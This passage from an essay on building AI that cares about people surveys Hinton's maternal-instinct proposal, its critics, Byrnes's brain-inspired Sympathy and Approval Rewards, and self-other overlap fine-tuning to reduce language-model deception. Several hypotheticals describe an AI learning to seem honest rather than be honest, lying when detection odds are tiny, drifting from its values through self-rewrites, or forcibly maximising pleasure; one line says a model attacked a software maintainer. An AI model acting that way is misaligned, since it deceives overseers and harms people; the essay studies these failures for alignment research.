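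LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun would hard-code subservience to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules such as "Don't run people over". His proposal is more specific than Hinton's about where care would be built in. But developers can test whether a robot has run someone over far more easily than whether it has shown empathy.

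Hinton repeated the proposal on Canadian radio in February 2026. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), a March update of an August 2025 article, quotes him as saying that AI systems "will be the mothers, and we will be the babies". He also says that short-term profits drive the companies' research and that researchers follow their curiosity. If so, neither the companies nor the researchers have much reason to work on care unless customers or governments demand it.

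In October 2026, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, Geoffrey Hinton questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would last once the system could modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which cites the news agency EFE. He still thought such a disposition was necessary, and told *The Telegraph* that if AI systems did not really care about people, "we're toast".

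His earlier argument covers only deliberate changes. An AI that wants to keep its care for humans could still damage it by accident while rewriting its code for another purpose. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of leaving the care intact, the chances are independent, and nothing restores the care once it is gone. The chance that the care survives 1,000 rewrites is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance per rewrite is 99.99%, the chance of surviving all 1,000 is about 90%.

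A caring AI would presumably check each new version, which should improve these odds. But each version would judge the next by its own understanding of care. If that understanding shifted slightly each time, every version might approve the next, even though the first version would have rejected the last.

### The limits of parental care in animals

Hamilton's rule, rB > C, helps explain why mothers care for their young. Suppose a mother's care gives a pup 2 extra offspring over its lifetime (B) and leaves her with 0.6 fewer (C). The relatedness between a mother and her pup (r) is 0.5, so rB is 1, which is more than 0.6, and selection favours the care. If the pup is unrelated to her, r and rB are both 0, and no benefit to the pup can outweigh the cost.

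People and AI systems share no genes, so kinship would give a freely evolving AI no reason to care for people. Hendrycks doubts that the prospect of help in return would give it one either. Boudry and Friederich note that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions, so they think evolved aliens might well share human vices such as selfishness.

Care has limits even between close relatives. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers described a conflict between parents and offspring over how much care each offspring should get. A mother is equally related to all her young, but each of them is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another month of milk is worth 0.6 offspring to a pup but prevents its mother from having a later pup, a full sibling, that would have been worth 1. Weighted by the mother's relatedness to each pup, the milk is worth 0.5 × 0.6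 = 0.3 and the later pup 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so selection on mothers favours weaning. Weighted by the pup's relatedness to itself and its sibling, the milk is worth 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 and the later pup 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so selection on pups favours demanding more milk.

Some mothers do not care for all their young. Hamster mothers may eat some of a large litter, and wild giant pandas that have twins usually raise only one. Human parents in many societies have abandoned or killed infants, often when they were very poor or had no help. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has argued that a human mother's commitment to a baby depends on her circumstances, including how much help she can expect. A mother's care is therefore conditional, even if the conditions hold for most mothers most of the time.

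Parents also direct their care at particular young. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb soon after birth and butts other lambs away. A bear may maul a hiker who comes too close to her cubs. Animals identify their young by simple signs, which other species can exploit. In a natural version of the problem with smiling faces, reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, because its open mouth and rapid calls trigger their urge to feed.

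### Which limits apply to engineers

Hamilton's rule describes what natural selection favours, but engineers can build things that selection would not produce. Breeders produced dogs that are devoted to people despite being unrelated to them. A developer can likewise decide that an AI will spend resources on people's welfare and get nothing back. Selection could again limit this kind of care if AI systems have to compete, since considerate systems might then lose out to less considerate ones, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

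Parent-offspring conflict comes from unequal relatedness, which an AI doesn't have. But an AI that looks after many people still has to divide its computing power and attention among them. Each person would have a reason to exaggerate their needs, like a pup that demands more milk.

Natural selection also made mothers' care depend on circumstances. Developers have no reason to do the same with an AI, but they might do it by accident. If every training example that rewarded care involved a user who could complain, the AI might learn to be considerate only towards people who can complain.

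Engineers alone choose whom an AI should care for. Hibbard wanted machines to love all humans, but companies train assistants mainly to satisfy their users. An assistant as protective of its user as a bear is of her cubs could endanger everyone else. Developers also have to make the AI respond to people's actual welfare rather than to signs of it, which natural selection never fully achieved in reed warblers.

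Over some 200 million years of mammalian evolution, mothers whose care failed left fewer descendants, so selection tested the instinct in every generation. Engineers can't test a superintelligence's care for humans over many generations and discard the failures, because a single failure might leave no chance to try again. Selection also never tested maternal care in an animal whose intelligence grew far beyond that of its ancestors within a few years.

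### Objections to the mother as a model

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. As Boran describes the objection, a machine can at best simulate caring, and simulated care does not guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change.

Hinton's proposal doesn't obviously require an AI to feel what a mother feels, though Thagard may be right that no AI can. A system could protect people reliably without hormones, just as a chess robot could resist being unplugged without fearing death. The worry about changing incentives is more serious, and it applies to real feelings too, as the record of abandoned infants shows.

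Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a respondent who agrees with Thagard but argues that biochemistry isn't the whole issue, because a system that simulates emotion does so strategically, to achieve something else. Researchers could test for this by looking at how a system treats people when it has nothing to gain from kindness and no sign that anyone is watching.

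Boran also calls the proposal sexist, though perhaps not in intent. She says it assumes that care is feminine and self-sacrifice comes naturally to women, and imagines a selfless mother cleaning up after the few privileged people who build AI. She would rather have governance and accountability. Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether maternal instinct exists at all.

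Fathers and adoptive parents can be as devoted as birth mothers, so "maternal" is a poor name for what Hinton wants. Replacing it with "parental" would remove some assumptions about women without changing the technical proposal. The change would not answer Boran's point about accountability, because a company could present its product as a loving parent and still avoid responsibility for what it does.

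Others dislike the role the proposal gives to people. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* describes the future Hinton expects as one in which people survive only if machines think they are worth keeping. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference as Hinton, called his idea "the wrong way to frame it". She wants human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Hinton could reply that people may be unable to keep control over a superintelligence, and that its care would then be the best they could hope for. The disagreement is then partly about whether anyone should build such a system.

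### Caregiving as a model

Research on human caregiving suggests a way to take the second objection into account. In *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016), the psychologist Alison Gopnik contrasts two ideas of a parent's job. A carpenter works towards a particular finished product, whereas a gardener provides conditions in which plants can flourish in ways nobody planned. Gopnik favours the gardener because, in her account, good carers use their greater power to help someone else develop and pursue their own goals, including goals the carer would not have chosen.

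An AI with this aim would also protect people's ability to make their own decisions. If someone wanted to learn to cook, for example, it would teach them rather than cook every meal. But carers also influence what people want. An AI that talks to someone every day could steer them towards easy goals, then help them achieve those goals while appearing to respect their choices.

Gopnik also argues that people come to love children by caring for them, as well as caring for them because they love them. If that is right, the attachment is partly learned, and developers might try to produce it in an AI through long practice at looking after people instead of building it in from the start. Nobody has shown that this would work.

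Gopnik co-edited a 2025 issue of the journal *Daedalus* on caregiving, which included an article by Brian Christian, a writer on AI. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), an announcement from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, says that Christian traces how alignment research has moved from simple rewards towards relationships that resemble care. Christian also draws on fiction, including E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", whose characters live alone in small rooms, talk to one another at a distance and depend on a machine for food and sleep. Few readers would want to live this way, but a reward based only on physical needs would score the machine highly because it meets those needs.

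Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggested that people feel empathy, including for animals, because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself.

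This would avoid having to teach an AI to care about one species that it doesn't belong to. But it would work only if the AI were sentient and used a model of itself to understand beings very unlike it. Such understanding also doesn't always lead to kindness, since a torturer can use it to work out what will hurt.

Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so care for sentient life in general might do little to keep humans in control. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best. If there were 1,000 sentient AIs for every person and an AI gave every AI and person equal weight, humans would account for about 0.1% of its concern. Partiality towards humans, like a mother's towards her own child, would help here if developers could build it into an AI.

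## Reward functions modelled on human social instincts

Proposals for caring AI, including Hinton's call for maternal instincts, mostly leave open what developers would write in the program. Steven Byrnes has worked on this problem since 2019. He rejects evolution as a model of how people will build AGI, but he thinks the human brain, a product of evolution, may show how to make an AI care about people. He wants to find out how the brain produces compassion, pride and the wish to be liked, and then adapt the useful parts.

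### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts out with random connections and gets its contents from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genome and supplies the innate drives, which act as the brain's reward function. For example, when the body is short of food, one group of cells in the hypothalamus produces hunger and rewards the learning part for finding food. These cells also reduce growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain.

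A reward function takes up very little of a program but largely determines what the program learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which would become superb at losing the board game Reversi if its programmers rewarded it for losing. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be.

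Choosing a reward function is harder than it looks. For example, a program can only punish the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad idea.

### Concepts the genome cannot point to

The steering part has some crude senses, such as brainstem circuits that respond to the skittering movement of a spider, but these are not enough for social life. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that you are stupid. To be hurt by it, you have to understand English, politics and Rita, and all of that knowledge is stored in connections that your cortex formed during your life. The genome contains nothing about Rita, yet the right pattern of activity in the cortex somehow has to set off an innate reaction in the steering part. Byrnes calls this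 the symbol grounding problem.

Alex Turner made a similar argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Researchers find it hard to locate a trained network's concept of a tree. The same difficulty applies to the genome and the concept of death, which a child learns after birth and which probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. Turner infers that the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening, and that it can't directly specify many other values and biases either.

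One critic replied that the genome could, in effect, store a few compressed pictures of trees. The developed brain could then connect an innate circuit to whichever cell responded most strongly to those pictures. This shows that "inaccessible" is too strong for concepts with a typical appearance. It is less clear how the method would work for death or a friend's disappointment.

Byrnes's own solution also uses a crude detector to find a learned representation. His example is imprinting, which happens in goslings between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. He suggests that a simple visual detector responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother and trains a second circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing then. The second circuit later stops learning and continues to respond to that particular goose, or to a boot if the gosling saw a boot instead.

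### How a friend's distress could become a reward

For feelings, Byrnes thinks the brain uses its own feelings as training data. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes the mechanism in detail. Suppose you are reading a menu in a café when your friend Zoe comes in, upset because she has failed her driving test. On Byrnes's account, the following happens in a fraction of a second:

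1. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to Zoe's face, voice or walk. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking about a person".
2. A reflex turns your eyes and attention towards Zoe, so your cortex represents her instead of the menu.
3. The signal briefly stops you from attending to your own body. The cells in your cortex that represent feelings normally have to match what your body reports. For a moment they don't, and they settle into whatever fits the thought of Zoe, which is distress.
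4. A small learning circuit, called a short-term predictor, turns this activity into a distress signal that the steering part can use. It learned to do this from your own experience, because the steering part gave it the right answer whenever you were upset.
5. The steering part now receives the signal for a person and the signal for distress together, which indicates that someone else is upset.
6. If the steering part has Zoe down as a friend, it produces a negative reward, and you want her to feel better. If it has her down as an enemy, it produces a positive one, and you enjoy her bad luck.

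The size of the reward also depends on your arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A simplified version of the last step is

r = f × a × v

where r is the reward, v is how good or bad Zoe seems to feel, a is your arousal, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If v is −0.8, a is 0.5 and f is 1, the reward is −0.4. If Zoe is an enemy and f is −1, it is +0.4. Your boss's annoyance affects you more than your neighbour's because a is larger.

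Byrnes calls the third and fourth steps a transient empathetic simulation. It is faster than what people usually mean by empathy, and it doesn't necessarily involve kindness, since envy depends on it too.

Your own body is not in distress when you react to Zoe's troubles, so ordinary training would treat the predictor's distress signal as a mistake and correct it until her troubles no longer affected you. Byrnes therefore thinks the brain stops training the predictor at such moments. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, because what a brain learns about its own rewards naturally extends to other people. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Developers might get some empathy without trying if Millidge is right, but they will have to build it if Byrnes is right.

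Thoughts alone can also trigger the process, through other predictors. For example, you can feel bad about Zoe's test when you hear about it by phone, even though your brainstem has no face to detect.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

*Social drives 1* (2025) divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether you see the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

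| | The person is not thinking about you | The person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward is positive when a friend or someone you admire seems to feel pleasure, and negative when they seem to feel displeasure. Approval Reward comes from the same circuit when the person's feelings are about you. Byrnes thinks it needs no extra mechanism, because eye contact strongly activates the circuit and someone who looks you in the eye is usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want people to be pleased with you in particular.

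People can also get Approval Reward by imagining how their friends would react, which is how Byrnes explains pride. This imagined approval could lead someone to return a lost wallet even if nobody would know.

He would leave the two hostile rewards out of an AI by fixing the friend setting at a positive value. But because the circuit detects other people's feelings by simulating them, an AI without spite might fail to recognise spite in people.

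Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what a powerful AI would do with Sympathy Reward alone. Such an AI would try to make people feel as much pleasure as possible, by any means, and would treat anyone who objected as an obstacle. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel bliss. Making the AI better at detecting happiness would not help, because the people on heroin really would feel pleasure.

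Sympathy gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks the main reason people don't do this is Approval Reward, which makes them want to be honest, follow norms and respect other people's wishes, and to take pride in doing so. These desires are partly about how they act, so they can rule out a method even when it would produce more pleasure.

Approval Reward can also teach an AI the wrong behaviour. Suppose an AI wants the approval of a supervisor called Hugh. Hugh expresses approval every time the AI gets a reward, but the AI is honest only some of those times. The AI may therefore learn to seem honest rather than to be honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn because it immediately affects how Hugh reacts.

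Byrnes hopes to avoid this by starting from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. He says a man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine, comes to admire people who know about it and then wants to be like them. In the second way, an AI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to admire clear, honest thinkers and take pride in being one. Byrnes would ask it to work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and to tell people its conclusions, however unwelcome. This is his favourite plan, although he writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail".

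### Three ways the design could fail

An AI with both rewards might still have the wrong moral circle, meaning the set of beings whose feelings matter to it. If the circle is too small, the AI may care as little about people as people do about bacteria. If it is too large, the AI may spend resources that people need on teddy bears. In humans, innate responses to faces and voices settle the clear cases, while culture influences the rest.

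Motives also influence whom we sympathize with. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and helping is only one way to end that discomfort. People can also look away, persuade themselves that the friend is fine, or start to see the friend as an enemy or as less than a person. An AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same reasons to deceive itself. Byrnes suggests giving it good detectors for human faces and speech, and tuning them to people rather than animals. That should help the AI sympathize with the right beings, but it would still have an incentive to look away.

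Another possibility is that good conduct depends on a balance of power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. Suppose a lie would bring a benefit of 1 and getting caught would bring a loss of 100. With a 2% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is 2, which outweighs the benefit. With a one-in-a-million chance, the expected loss is only 0.0001, and a superintelligence might often face odds like that.

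Byrnes presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist about whether an AI's pride in looking good to people can survive an extreme imbalance of power. The optimist points out that people can want to look good to a cartoon character, who can't catch them and whom they can't brainwash. The pessimist replies that such pride may need occasional contact with real people who could catch you, since people often behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is weak evidence because he is only one politician and his power had limits. Byrnes concludes that some pride can survive the imbalance, but only if the AI's motives form in the right way.

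The third danger is that the AI's goals about outcomes will gradually displace its virtues. An AI that wanted to maximize pleasure but also to follow society's norms might slowly change the norms. It could then fill the universe with pleasure without breaking any norm that people still held. The optimist replies that an AI which cared about its own conduct would notice what it was doing and disapprove.

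Byrnes also argues that a very weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, so some strength in between should work. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength. The right strength might also change as the AI becomes more capable, in which case developers could not find it by testing weaker systems.

Developers would also have to decide whether the AI should stop learning what to feel. If it keeps learning from people's reactions, new technology will eventually create situations in which those reactions are a poor guide, as modern inventions did for the humans in Byrnes's story of Ev. If it stops, as goslings do, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes leans towards letting it keep learning, partly because people keep learning too.

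### What is known about the brain

Byrnes is less confident about the more specific parts of his theory. He has no doubts about the two-part division, the innate detectors or the predictors, and he is fairly confident about the brief simulation of other people's feelings. He calls the circuit for compassion and spite "much more new and speculative". As far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He can also only guess where the "thinking about a person" signal is, and suggests looking for it by finding the brain's innate face detector and tracing its connections.

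Research on rodents supports part of the theory by showing that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can control innate social behaviour. Byrnes also cites a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. Byrnes concedes that both results could be explained without his circuit, because rats might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

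In an experiment described by USC Dornsife, people came to care more about someone whose joy had been linked to a reward for themselves, and they still cared after the rewards stopped. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that the brain comes to treat people as friends when good things happen around them. But the researchers compare the effect to Pavlovian conditioning, which might explain it without a special circuit for friendship.

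The theory is also hard to test by observing people. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, people with more of one would presumably have more of the other, but Byrnes's impression is that the two vary fairly independently. He explains this by differences in what activates the circuit. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across the room will mostly learn to want approval. This explanation could fit almost any mixture of the two. He also predicts, more specifically, that people with low arousal will tend to seek status more than they feel compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

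Some researchers reject Byrnes's starting point. If Cosmides and Tooby are right about how much of the mind the genome specifies, the grounding problem is smaller than he thinks. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. Byrnes agrees that the brain doesn't use the algorithms in current AI papers, but he uses "reinforcement learning" in a broader sense from psychology, for the tendency to repeat actions that led to good results.

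The design might still work if the neuroscience is wrong, since an AI doesn't need to use the same mechanism as the brain. But developers would then lose much of their reason to trust it, which is that a similar mechanism already makes many people kind.

### From brain-like AI to language models

Byrnes designed this for an AI that does not exist yet. He imagines that someone has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and has built a powerful AI that learns continually from rewards. The AI is so far ruthless, and its programmers ask him what reward function to write. He also assumes that efforts to pause AI have failed and that other groups will build similar systems within a year or two. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction even with a good design.

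In 2025 he gave two reasons to expect such systems to replace language models. People can found and run companies, which he said language models could not do, and a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars have taken experts 15 years and billions of dollars. Commenters replied that new drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that people have spent a century adapting roads to human drivers. Language models have improved quickly since then, so very capable AI may arrive without a brain-like design.

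Some of the problems Byrnes describes are easier with language models. A brain-like AI would have to form concepts of human feelings by watching people, perhaps on YouTube, and programmers would then have to find those concepts inside it. A language model already has many such concepts from its training text, and researchers can locate some of them, as they did with honesty. Language models also imitate people who care about approval, so they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. He accepts this, but takes no position on whether the behaviour would last in more powerful models.

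The questions about reward carry over more directly. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that companies now write documents describing the character they want a model to have, and another model uses them to score its answers during reinforcement learning. The scoring model can reward only the honesty it can recognise, so developers still penalise only the lies they catch.

People make excuses for ignoring someone's suffering, and Claude Mythos 5's motivated reasoning about the software maintainer may be similar. However, the model also attacked when it said the maintainer was real.

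*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) tests a related idea on language models. Its method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, trains a model to represent itself and others more similarly. The researchers run the model on a prompt about itself and a matching prompt about someone else, then use gradient descent to adjust its weights so that its internal activity on the two prompts becomes more alike. One measure of the difference is the average squared gap between the two sets of activity. For example, if a unit's values on the two prompts move from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.5, its squared gap falls from 0.36 to 0.04.

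The researchers fine-tuned three models five times each, with different random seeds, which took about 65 minutes in total. They then tested each of the 15 resulting models on 250 examples of a scenario where it could deceive someone. The fine-tuning made the models less deceptive. This is useful evidence that a small change to a model's internal activity can affect its honesty, but the tests covered only one kind of scenario, so they provide little evidence about long tasks with real consequences.

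The method also differs from Byrnes's circuit, which needs a separate signal that the distress is Zoe's, so that the brain can respond by helping her. Overlap training instead makes the model represent itself and others more similarly. A model that confuses what it knows with what a user knows may be unable to deceive the user, but it will also struggle to explain something the user has misunderstood, and it won't necessarily care whether the user is happy. Later training may also remove the overlap if it rewards the model for telling itself and others apart, as many ordinary tasks would.
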